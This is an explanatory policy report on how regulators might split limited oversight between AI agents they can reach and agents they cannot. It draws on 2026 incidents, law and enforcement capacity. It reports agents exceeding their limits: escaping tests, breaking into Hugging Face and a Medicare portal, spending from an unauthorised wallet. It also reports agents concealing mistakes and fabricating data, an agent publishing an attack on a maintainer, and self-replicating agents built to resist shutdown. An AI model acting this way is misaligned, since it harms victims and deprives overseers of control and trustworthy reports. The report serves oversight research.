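# Allocating oversight effort between governable and ungovernable AI agents

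## What is the choice between widening oversight and concentrating it?

AI agents are systems that use an AI model to plan and take actions through software tools with little human direction. Companies use them to write code, process insurance claims and answer customers. Private individuals run them on their own computers to shop, make bookings and post online. The regulators and companies that supervise agents have limited staff and money, and they cannot reach every agent equally well. They can inspect, correct or shut down some agents, but others run out of sight or belong to people nobody has identified. The allocation problem is how to divide oversight effort between these two groups.

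Suppose a national regulator has ten inspectors. Four large companies supply agents to millions of users, and the inspectors can read those companies' logs and order changes. Tens of thousands of other agents are run by individuals using free, open-source programs such as OpenClaw, which turns a language model into an agent. The regulator comes across these agents in complaints and on websites, but it can't identify their operators. It could use its inspectors to find the operators and bring them under its rules, a strategy called extension-first. Or it could take a severity-first approach and send the inspectors to the four companies to guard against the worst things those companies' agents might do.

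Agents are harder to supervise than ordinary software because the operator's instructions don't settle what they will do. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents can also adapt to instructions that leave much unspecified. Nobody can therefore clear an agent's conduct in advance by reading its instructions. An overseer, meaning whoever supervises agents and can impose consequences, needs access to the running agent or to someone who answers for it.

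An AI agent is governable for an overseer if the overseer can detect and correct it, either directly or through a responsible person. Otherwise it is ungovernable for that overseer. The enforcement boundary is the line between these two groups. Oversight effort means the resources (staff, money, computing power, political capital) that the overseer can devote to either side of the boundary.

### The four parts of reach

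Reach means being able to detect an agent, attribute it to someone, correct or stop it, and penalise someone for what it did. An overseer can often do some of these but not others.

In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from the closed environment in which the company was testing it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but did not know whose agent was responsible. OpenAI had separately noticed something odd in its own evaluation, and the agent's origin became clear only when the two investigations connected. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) recounts the incident and explains that the victim sees what the agent does, while the provider, the company that hosts the model, sees the requests to that model and the account behind them. Neither can match the agent's actions to those requests without the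 other's evidence.

In a smaller case from February 2026, anyone could read an agent's posts, but almost nobody could intervene. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python library matplotlib, rejected code from an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun, and the agent published a 1,100-word attack on him. Its operator came forward anonymously six days later. According to the operator's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent ran on OpenClaw and switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it was doing. To stop the agent, Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

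An agent can also be stopped in one place but not in others. If an agent floods a website with malformed requests, the website can revoke its access credentials and block its network address, but *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out that the agent can carry on at other services.

Unlike the other parts of reach, penalties need a person or an organisation to bear them. Reid and colleagues observe that deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to agents, whose identities are transient. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), an experiment with a simulated society of AI agents, reports that one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and continued to offend. The paper concludes that courts, contracts and liability still work on the organisations that run agents. An overseer can therefore stop an agent without knowing whose it is, but must find that out before it can penalise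 anyone.

### Whose boundary?

Whether an agent is ungovernable depends on who is overseeing it. A provider can suspend the account behind an agent within minutes, while a regulator in the foreign country where the agent does its damage may be unable to order the suspension or learn the account holder's name. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) makes the general point that a provider can keep full control of a population of agents even when the lawful authority has lost control of it.

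Deploying organisations also have limits on what they can control. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by how far the agents involved are bound by common governance. Where one organisation runs every agent, it can change any of them. Where several organisations share a platform, each controls its own agents and depends on agreed rules for the rest. On the open internet, there may be no common rules. A firm that fully controls its own purchasing agent can therefore have no control over the agent on the other side of the negotiation.

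Law also affects which agents can be governed. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not count someone using a system for a personal, non-professional activity as a "deployer". Technology may eventually put some agents beyond anyone's control, such as self-sovereign agents, which pay for their own operation and move between hosts, or what *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls "unstoppable autonomous agents".

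Whether an agent is ungovernable is independent of whether it is dangerous. An agent that runs on a downloaded model in someone's spare room and only renames holiday photographs is unknown to regulators, but it doesn't need their oversight. Chocron and colleagues cite a far more dangerous case, an espionage campaign in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty targets. Although the group controlled the prompts and the tools, the agent was within Anthropic's reach because the model ran on the provider's side and its use left a record against an account.

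### What a penalty is worth

Where an overseer works through penalties, their force depends on two numbers. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in 1968 in an essay that a later volume reprinted, Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*: a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. The probability of conviction and the size of the punishment both lower that benefit. Multiplied together, they give the expected sanction. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, reduce the decision to one inequality for someone indifferent to risk. The person goes ahead if and only if

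gain > probability of being caught × fine.

If an operator has a 5% chance of being caught and the fine is $200,000, the expected sanction is 0.05 × $200,000 = $10,000. The operator will let an agent send fraudulent messages to gain $15,000, but not to gain $8,000.

A larger fine can make up for a lower probability of being caught, up to a point. To make offenders face the full harm they cause, the fine should equal the harm divided by that probability, a formula that Polinsky and Shavell trace back to Bentham. Rare but heavy penalties are attractive because raising the fine costs little, whereas raising the probability requires more police, judges and, in this case, inspectors. But a fine cannot take more than the offender owns. If the chance of catching an operator falls from 5% to 0.1%, the fine that keeps the expected sanction at $10,000 rises to $10 million, which hardly any private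 individual could pay. No fine works when the probability is zero, and it is at or near zero for an anonymous operator beyond the enforcement boundary.

Becker also noted a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of punishment affects offending more than changing its severity. In his model, this is true when offenders like risk. If operators of rogue agents also like risk, heavy fines are an even poorer substitute for finding them.

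The theory of crime fits the operators of AI agents, with one adjustment. Many harmful agents belong to people who never wanted the harm and have no criminal profit to weigh against the fine. Polinsky and Shavell's notion of gain still covers these people, because it includes the savings from skipping a precaution. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, described supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words, which saved the time that proper supervision would have taken. An expected sanction can make such savings unattractive. The theory does not fit the agent itself, for the reason already given. An overseer that can correct an agent directly does not need the theory, because a provider that closes an account stops the model calls made through it, whatever the operator thinks about fines.

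### Severity, and harm that nobody can undo

Severity here means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. In the AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives it, the combination of the two is "risk", and "severity" is the size of the harm alone. A 1% chance of a $500 million loss has a severity of $5 million, while an even chance of a $1 million loss has a severity of $500,000. The unlikely disaster is ten times as severe, though in most years the overseer will see only the smaller loss.

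For AI agents, the probabilities are often guesses, and an overseer's guesses are worst for the agents it cannot observe. Any ranking by severity will therefore be more reliable for companies that share their logs than for operators that don't.

Simple multiplication also treats repairable and irreparable losses alike. A bank may be able to recall a mistaken payment, but nobody can make medical records secret again once an agent has posted them publicly. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that regulators who don't know the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should give something up now to keep the "option" of preventing it once they know more. That option is worth most when the uncertainty is great and the overseer expects to learn.

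*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) separates the option argument from another idea of irreversibility. Every loss is irreversible in the trivial sense that time runs one way. When people call the extinction of a species irreversible, they often mean that it differs in kind from a loss of money, which does not imply any particular premium for keeping options open. The paper is about the environment, but the option argument applies to any overseer that faces uncertain and permanent harm.

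The argument does not clearly favour either strategy. It gives a reason to put extra safeguards on the gravest risks within reach, but also a reason to build systems for tracing agents before anyone knows how much harm untraced agents will do, since those systems provide the option to act later.

### Two strategies, one budget

The best short case for extension-first starts with the operators whom nobody can find, who face no expected sanction however large the fines. Stricter rules for everyone else may even add to their number through displacement, in which activity moves from places with strict enforcement to places with little or none. Extension also makes later cases easier, because once victims and providers have a routine for matching a complaint to an account, each new case takes less work. And since an overseer can rank only the risks it knows about, the worst one may be missing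 from its list. Shambaugh made the practical version of this case before the operator surfaced, in a post that the AI Incident Database's *Report 6893* (2026) reproduces. He argued that self-regulation by the major AI companies will not help with open-source models on people's personal computers, and he called for rules on agent identification, operator liability and traceable ownership.

A severity-first approach spends inspectors' time where it prevents the most harm. If a few failures account for most of the expected damage, and the overseer already has the power to make them less likely, it should use that power before looking for more agents to supervise. A single order to a large provider can change the behaviour of an agent with millions of users. Tracing unsupervised agents might fail altogether, and where it succeeds, it will tend to find people who were not hiding, most of whom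 will be running something like the photograph sorter.

Chan and colleagues note that identifiers for agents are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas tools that let a user intervene in an agent's actions, or undo them, help immediately even if few people adopt them. They suggest that this could be a reason for actors with very tight resources to favour tools that do not depend on wide adoption, though they take no position on overall priorities.

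A regulator with ten inspectors can widen oversight only by reviewing the large providers less. Suppose an inspector can complete ten thorough reviews at those providers in a year, or trace forty operators. Moving five inspectors to tracing gives up fifty reviews and finds 200 operators. If each review would have removed $200,000 of expected harm, the regulator forgoes $10 million in harm reduction. To make up for that, it must be able to prevent an average of $50,000 in harm from each operator it finds. Most hobbyists will fall far short of that, but one operator running a large fraud could account for the whole $10 million.

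These figures are invented and omit several considerations. Tracing may still bring benefits in later years, and some measures, such as checking the identity of a provider's account holders, serve both aims. The fiftieth review may also be worth much less than the first, which affects whether to split the inspectors between the aims or concentrate them on one. But the example shows that the decision depends on how many agents are really out of reach, how much of the serious harm they cause, and whether the operators that inspectors can find are the ones who matter.

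## Which AI agents can overseers reach today?

There is no census of AI agents, and the ones overseers can't reach are the hardest to count. It is easier to describe how reach declines as agents move from a large company's servers to hardware that no single party controls. The table is written from a national regulator's perspective. Its classes overlap, since an agent on someone's laptop may also be abroad.

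| Agents | Detect | Attribute | Correct or stop | Penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a provider's servers | Through the provider | Through the provider's accounts | Through the provider | Yes |
| Run by a known firm on systems it controls | If the firm discloses them | Yes | By order to the firm | Yes |
| Self-hosted on a downloaded model | Rarely | Rarely | Only through the operator | Only after finding the operator |
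| Under foreign jurisdiction | By their effects | With foreign help | Only at local services | Rarely |
| On decentralised infrastructure | Often, from public ledgers | Sometimes | No single party can | Sometimes, but the agent keeps running |
| Self-sovereign | By their effects | Doubtful | No single party can | Perhaps nobody answers for it |

### Agents with a company behind them

Agents that run on a provider's servers are the easiest to govern, because the provider can see their requests and close the accounts behind them. A regulator with authority over the provider therefore has all four parts of reach through the provider. Detection is the weak point, because the regulator mostly relies on what the provider tells it. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports that the European Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a report required by EU law about an incident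 in May. OpenAI's models had got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes Ruby software. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

Firms also run agents on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without further permission from the developer. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, on servers in the United States. The models power an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which relays a congressional investigation. Airbnb had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, and Alibaba cannot recall the copies, but American authorities can identify and locate Airbnb.

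Overseers may not know that a firm is using such a model at all. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which published the investigation in November with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. It attributed their adoption to cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best models. The report offers case studies of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, but no national count. Smalley (2026) notes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that all three firms briefed the lawmakers on how they used the models. When an overseer has a reason to contact a known firm, reaching it can take little more than a letter.

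A firm's own control depends on whom its agents deal with. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, call the three tiers described earlier singular governance, federated governance and open environments. Under singular governance, an organisation trusts its agents because it knows where they came from. Under federated governance, members rely on shared rules and infrastructure. In an open environment, a firm has to contain and verify every interaction, although participants may voluntarily adopt common standards.

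A firm chooses its tier when it decides where to deploy, and it can misjudge which tier that is. If a company builds a help-desk agent for human customers and one of them sends an OpenClaw agent instead, the system includes an agent the company does not govern. Consumers can send an agent without asking anyone, whereas an employee would usually need approval from a risk or compliance department.

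Such mixing seems limited for now. In mid-2026, the industry representatives whom Reid and colleagues consulted mostly described internal productivity agents, whose output people or programs can check, and narrowly scoped agents for customers. The researchers had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions. If that holds beyond the firms they spoke to, most business agents are still in the tier where one organisation can change all of them. That organisation may still fail to monitor them, because agents can act faster than the people assigned to review them.

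### Agents on people's own machines

A self-hosted agent runs on hardware that its operator controls. Mavračić observes in *Governing AI that actually listens* that central visibility into OpenClaw disappears once someone deploys the agent. OpenClaw also has no central off switch and no way to repair every copy at once, according to a VentureBeat report that Claw Times reposted. Operators have to update each copy by hand.

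How far overseers can still reach an agent depends on where its model runs. OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 31 August 2026, and 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026) reports that the installer looks for a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an API key (a credential for access to a provider's model) or a model on the user's own computer. If the agent uses a subscription or a key, the provider still receives its requests and can refuse them. MJ Rathbun's operator weakened even that control by switching between providers.

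Overseers cannot go through a provider to reach an agent that runs on a local model. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, note that a Mac Mini can run a compressed model with 27 billion parameters, where regimes that monitor data centres would not detect it. They also cite a review by Casper and colleagues of the standard safety tools for closed models, such as input and output filters and central monitoring. None of these tools gives reliable assurance for a model that anyone can modify.

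A regulator therefore cannot detect a locally run agent or attribute it to an operator, and it lacks the other two parts of reach only for that reason. The operator is an ordinary person or firm who can switch the agent off and pay a fine, so a regulator that finds the operator regains those two parts as well. This makes self-hosted agents the natural target for an extension-first strategy.

Counts of OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet in early 2026 differ more than twentyfold. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, identified 21,639 on 31 January. Two months later Censys confirmed 63,070, according to longform.social. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, reports more than 500,000 for late March. Etay Maor of the security firm Cato Networks got a number of that size from one live search during an interview. He searched Censys's own data, so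 his count is probably higher because his search was looser. Censys's figures are safer because the company checked each machine for responses that identify the program.

All of these numbers are a poor guide for a regulator because scans find only the agents that operators exposed, by mistake or by choice. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so scans miss operators who kept the default, which would include anyone trying to hide. Exposure also makes attribution harder, because an attacker may be directing the agent instead of the person who installed it. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* describes a scan by the security firm SecurityScorecard that found 12,812 installations through which attackers could take complete control of the machine.

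An overseer could instead look at the supply of add-ons. *After the Party* (2026) found that OpenClaw's registry of "skills", which give agents new abilities, nearly doubled between March and July 2026. The security scanners in the study caught only 22% to 61% of the skills they should have flagged. But downloads were highly concentrated, so reviewing only the popular skills would cover much of what people install.

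### Agents abroad

An AI agent based abroad may be fully governable by someone else, but the regulator in the place where it causes harm usually needs foreign help to do more than observe the damage.

The European Union has tried to narrow this gap by law. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the AI Act applies to companies that place AI on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to systems whose outputs people use in the EU. The EU's power to enforce this comes mainly from control over its own market. The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for general-purpose models, can ask a provider to restrict a model in Europe or withdraw it. That does little to stop an agent from attacking European websites from a server outside Europe, and it doesn't affect copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

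American authorities have no control over how Chinese developers such as Alibaba train their open-weight models, but they can govern how American companies such as Airbnb use them.

### Agents that no single party can stop

Some agents run on infrastructure designed to prevent outside control. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) define infrastructural hardness as the degree to which the underlying technical systems resist unilateral intervention, termination or collapse. An agent on an ordinary cloud server has low hardness however capable it is, because the cloud company can shut it down. Hardness rises when many independent computers share the work, when only the agent holds the cryptographic keys to its money, and when nobody can alter its code after deployment.

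Hu and Rong describe six layers, each of which can add to hardness. The lowest two are physical cables and internet protocols. Above them is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and then a market in which independent owners rent out computing power. The fifth layer is a sealed section of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, and the sixth is the agent itself. Suppliers at every level have a reason not to answer for what happens above them. The owner of a rented machine, for instance, cannot see what is running in its sealed section.

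Agents on Spore.fun, a platform where agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens and create new agents, are among the hardest for overseers to reach. Hu and Rong report that even the platform's developers cannot terminate an agent after deployment or obtain its keys. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own cryptocurrency holdings, was easier to reach because it depended on an account that the social network X could suspend.

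Their later paper distinguishes two governance failures. In an accountability gap, nobody can identify a person to hold responsible. In an incapacitation gap, the person is known but cannot change the running system. Hu and Rong illustrate the second with a case that did not involve AI. A court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running on the Ethereum blockchain. Such a sentence may still deter other developers.

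Hardness is defined only in terms of action by one party alone, so a large enough majority of the computers that maintain a blockchain could still act together to stop an agent. The agent is also vulnerable to failure at every layer it depends on. It can be easier to detect than an agent on a laptop, because the ledger records its transactions publicly. Overseers most clearly lack the power to stop it.

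Self-sovereign agents would add financial independence. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define one as a persistent AI system that obtains and manages the resources it needs to keep running, and that makes and carries out its own plans online with no continuing human involvement. They set out four levels on the way there:

- **Level 1.** A person supplies the accounts, computing power and money, and can end the agent by stopping the program or revoking its credentials.
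- **Level 2.** The agent covers its own costs but still depends on a particular host or account, so the host can shut it down.
- **Level 3.** The agent can set up copies of itself on new hosts, and removing one copy no longer ends it.
- **Level 4.** The agent also revises its strategies, tools and code when platforms or markets change.

Two conditions mark the transitions. An agent reaches level 2 when

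expected revenue ≥ running costs,

where the costs include model use, tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts. Below that point, the agent stops when its money runs out unless somebody tops it up, and an overseer can go to that person. Above it, cutting off the sponsor achieves nothing.

Level 3 becomes practical when

rate at which new copies appear > rate at which others remove them.

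Suppose 40 copies of an agent exist, and each week overseers remove ten and six new ones appear. The population shrinks by four a week and is gone in ten weeks. If twelve appear each week, the same effort only slows the growth. Whether an agent is ungovernable in this sense depends partly on how much effort overseers put into removal.

As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no fully self-sovereign agent. Partial versions such as Truth Terminal and the Spore.fun agents exist, but most depend on a single source of income, typically a novelty cryptocurrency. The paper's main evidence that agents have difficulty earning income is a 2025 test in which leading agents successfully completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. Agents have improved greatly since, so that figure probably understates what they can earn now.

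Other figures in the paper suggest that an agent could plausibly break even. One developer reported that an agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. The AI company MiniMax puts the cost of running its M2.5 model at roughly a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. These figures come from different systems, and MiniMax's may leave out hosting, tools and fees, but an agent could still break even in a narrow niche. Qu and colleagues see further obstacles in keeping an agent reliable over long periods and in having it modify itself without breaking what already works.

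They also expect the first self-sovereign agents to share a wallet with their developers, because the developers will want the profits. A developer who can withdraw the money can hinder the agent, and an overseer can penalise the developer. The earliest of these agents may therefore not be fully independent.

### What the laws cover

The laws on advanced AI bind mainly the companies that build it. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must notify the AI Office, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets out the duties in more detail. When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 providers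 had signed it and Meta had refused. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must assess four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those intended for use in education or the courts. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, but the Act does not clearly require the firms that deploy them to carry out the providers' oversight measures. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

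Many agents may never come under the high-risk rules, because classification depends on intended use and an agent can be used for almost anything. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 narrow this gap by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses. A disclaimer alone is not enough.

As the previous section explained, deployers' duties do not apply to private individuals who use agents for personal purposes. Hu and Rong add that the Act's exemptions for open-source AI presuppose an identifiable provider and do not address developers who use pseudonyms. Like a product safety law, the Act focuses on when a product goes on the market, and legal experts told Soares that it is unclear how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Both the RubyGems and Gemini incidents came from models in testing.

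American states tie duties to the size of the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must report critical incidents within 15 days, but those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

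Gardhouse and colleagues see an advantage in not having to decide in advance what an agent is for, but they object that this approach may miss highly capable agents that smaller companies develop or deploy. It also leaves out most operators. SB 53 would not have applied to MJ Rathbun's operator, who ran an agent but did not develop its models. Lawmakers have in effect chosen severity-first by placing the heaviest duties on a few developers of the most capable models and leaving almost everyone else to ordinary law.

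### Who enforces Europe's rules

Which authority enforces the AI Act depends on what was built and who built it. National market surveillance authorities, which already police product safety, generally enforce the rules for high-risk systems, and the AI Office enforces those for general-purpose models. If one company built both the system and the model underneath, the AI Office handles both. If a firm builds a high-risk recruitment agent on another company's model, the national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. A failure may result from the combination of the two, and the evidence is spread across the companies that supplied them. The Commission can fine a company, but if the company refuses to cooperate, the Commission must rely on national authorities for any physical coercion.

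Both levels have wide legal powers, including access to documents and, under certain conditions, source code, but they are short of staff to use them. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, and that only two of its six units deal with the rules on agents. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 for the Act as a whole. METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, has 30 staff working almost entirely on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models.

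The AI Office's lower pay makes recruitment harder. Its senior technical posts pay between $52,000 and $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. National authorities compete for the same people, and many were still deciding their size and structure when Gardhouse and colleagues wrote. Germany's draft law proposed 100 posts.

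The AI Office has sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. Even if all 125 of its staff worked only on these requests, there would be about four people per provider. Any search for agents beyond the Act's reach would have to rely on the same small staff.

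## Do the gravest risks lie inside or outside current oversight?

Concentrating on severe risks makes most sense if the worst of them come from agents that an overseer can already correct. In 2026, agents from several leading AI companies entered other organisations' computer systems during training or testing. The developers could have shut these agents down, but in several cases they learned what had happened only weeks or months later.

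### Agents that got out of the laboratory

The July break-in at Hugging Face began as an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in, and OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team had seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not realise how much of this was going on, and testing resumed after engineers rebuilt the affected system.

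By 11 July, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking whether the attack had affected its own data, according to Fortune (2026). On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and a day later they linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents had also accessed four other services, as Abdullahi reports in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

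OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point, because the models never left its computers. Hugging Face could only remove the agents from its own servers. A regulator would have needed OpenAI's help, and OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. OpenAI has since admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

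OpenAI took much longer to notice an intrusion in Australia. On 19 June, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, three months after the breach.

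Only OpenAI could have stopped that agent, which had presumably finished its task long before August. By then, the Australian authorities could still repair the portal, but they could no longer intervene. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The four most recently published all happened in June, and the company learned of three of them only in August or September, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent paid with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. In another, which OpenAI rated critical, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second AI model grading that agent's work did not consistently flag the problem. Six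 of the 19 cases, published in September, included attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

Other developers had similar incidents. Soares reports that in Google's test, the Gemini model found information online and guessed login details that it treated as within the scope of the exercise. Google was running the test and could have ended it, but the public learned of it only in September. Anthropic and Meta revealed that their agents had hacked companies after getting internet access by mistake, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Martin notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that most of the models in that summer's incidents got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

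Tests by outside evaluators carry the same danger. OpenAI has reported incidents in tests by two of them, including the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models. The institute had given agents internet access to make the test conditions closer to those of a real attacker.

The known damage from the OpenAI cases was modest. OpenAI says its agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. But they also gained administrator-level control over parts of the company's systems, and anyone who wanted to cause harm could have used that control to do far more damage. That potential damage counts towards the severity of the cases.

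### Models that nobody has released

A review at the point of release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of it. Writing for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, Toh argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence for this. A developer has its most capable model before anyone else does and may switch off safeguards to find out what the model can do.

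Developers have already tightened their controls. OpenAI has blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, and it now monitors all such runs for misbehaviour. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. A new legal duty might add little if these measures work, but the companies adopted them after the intrusions and can relax them when a deadline approaches. An outside overseer could at least check that the measures stay in place.

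Stricter isolation also makes it harder to learn what a real attacker could do, which is why the UK institute gave agents internet access. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators spell out what they may require, potentially including limits on internet access until a developer fixes its safety problems. That would restrict developers with a poor record without making every test less realistic.

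The European Commission maintains that the AI Act's duties on providers of advanced models already apply from the start of training until the models are retired, though the previous section described doubts about its powers before release. Whatever the law allows, a regulator taking a severity-first approach would have to see more of what happens inside companies it already supervises. This would extend oversight in a sense, but it is much easier than tracing anonymous operators because the regulator knows whom to ask.

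### What the strongest models can do

In December 2026, the UK institute published the most striking evidence so far that the most capable agents are within reach of current oversight. It had tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute's earlier networks each contained a weak path for models to find, but AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having no intentionally planted route to compromise. According to Constantin in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

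| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the company's label for a dangerous level of hacking ability.

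The conditions favoured the models. The institute had disabled their safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warns that the result does not mean a user of the public version could break into a real company. Alert defenders might also have noticed an intruder during the 15 hours a typical run took.

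The disabled safeguards matter most to an overseer. OpenAI can apply them to every user because the model runs on its servers. If an inspector finds a gap and OpenAI closes it, the fix covers everyone who uses the model, including people no regulator could identify.

But agents well below this level can do serious damage. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, yet agents running on it took part in the Hugging Face intrusion and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Real organisations leave passwords exposed and put off security fixes, so an open-weight model could threaten many of them long before it matches GPT-6.2 Astra.

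### How long the lead lasts

The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lagged the most advanced models in cybersecurity by six to ten months in its internal evaluations in 2025. It has measured narrower gaps since, but cautioned that the newer finding does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the recent jumps in ability of closed models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If those jumps depended on methods or computing power that open-weight developers lack, the lag could grow.

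Risks that fall inside current oversight move outside it when open-weight models catch up with closed ones. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models match its hacking ability after six months, the low end of the institute's 2025 range, anyone will be able to download that ability by about May 2027. If the lag is three months, they could do so in February. OpenAI expects that open-source models will soon match the capabilities its agents showed in July.

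Controlling the leading models therefore gives defenders more time, and how much depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Suppose unrestricted access to a new capability would cause $10 million of expected harm a month, and controls on the leading models prevent 80% of it. The controls would prevent $48 million of harm over a six-month lag, but only $24 million over a three-month lag. After that, attackers can switch to an open-weight model, and the controls prevent only the harm that still requires a leading model. The benefit lasts longer if software makers and their customers use the delay to fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit.

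This arithmetic applies to people who choose a model to misuse it, but not in the same way to accidents during development. Each new generation of closed models starts out in a laboratory, so the danger that its agents will escape from a test there remains, however quickly open-weight models follow.

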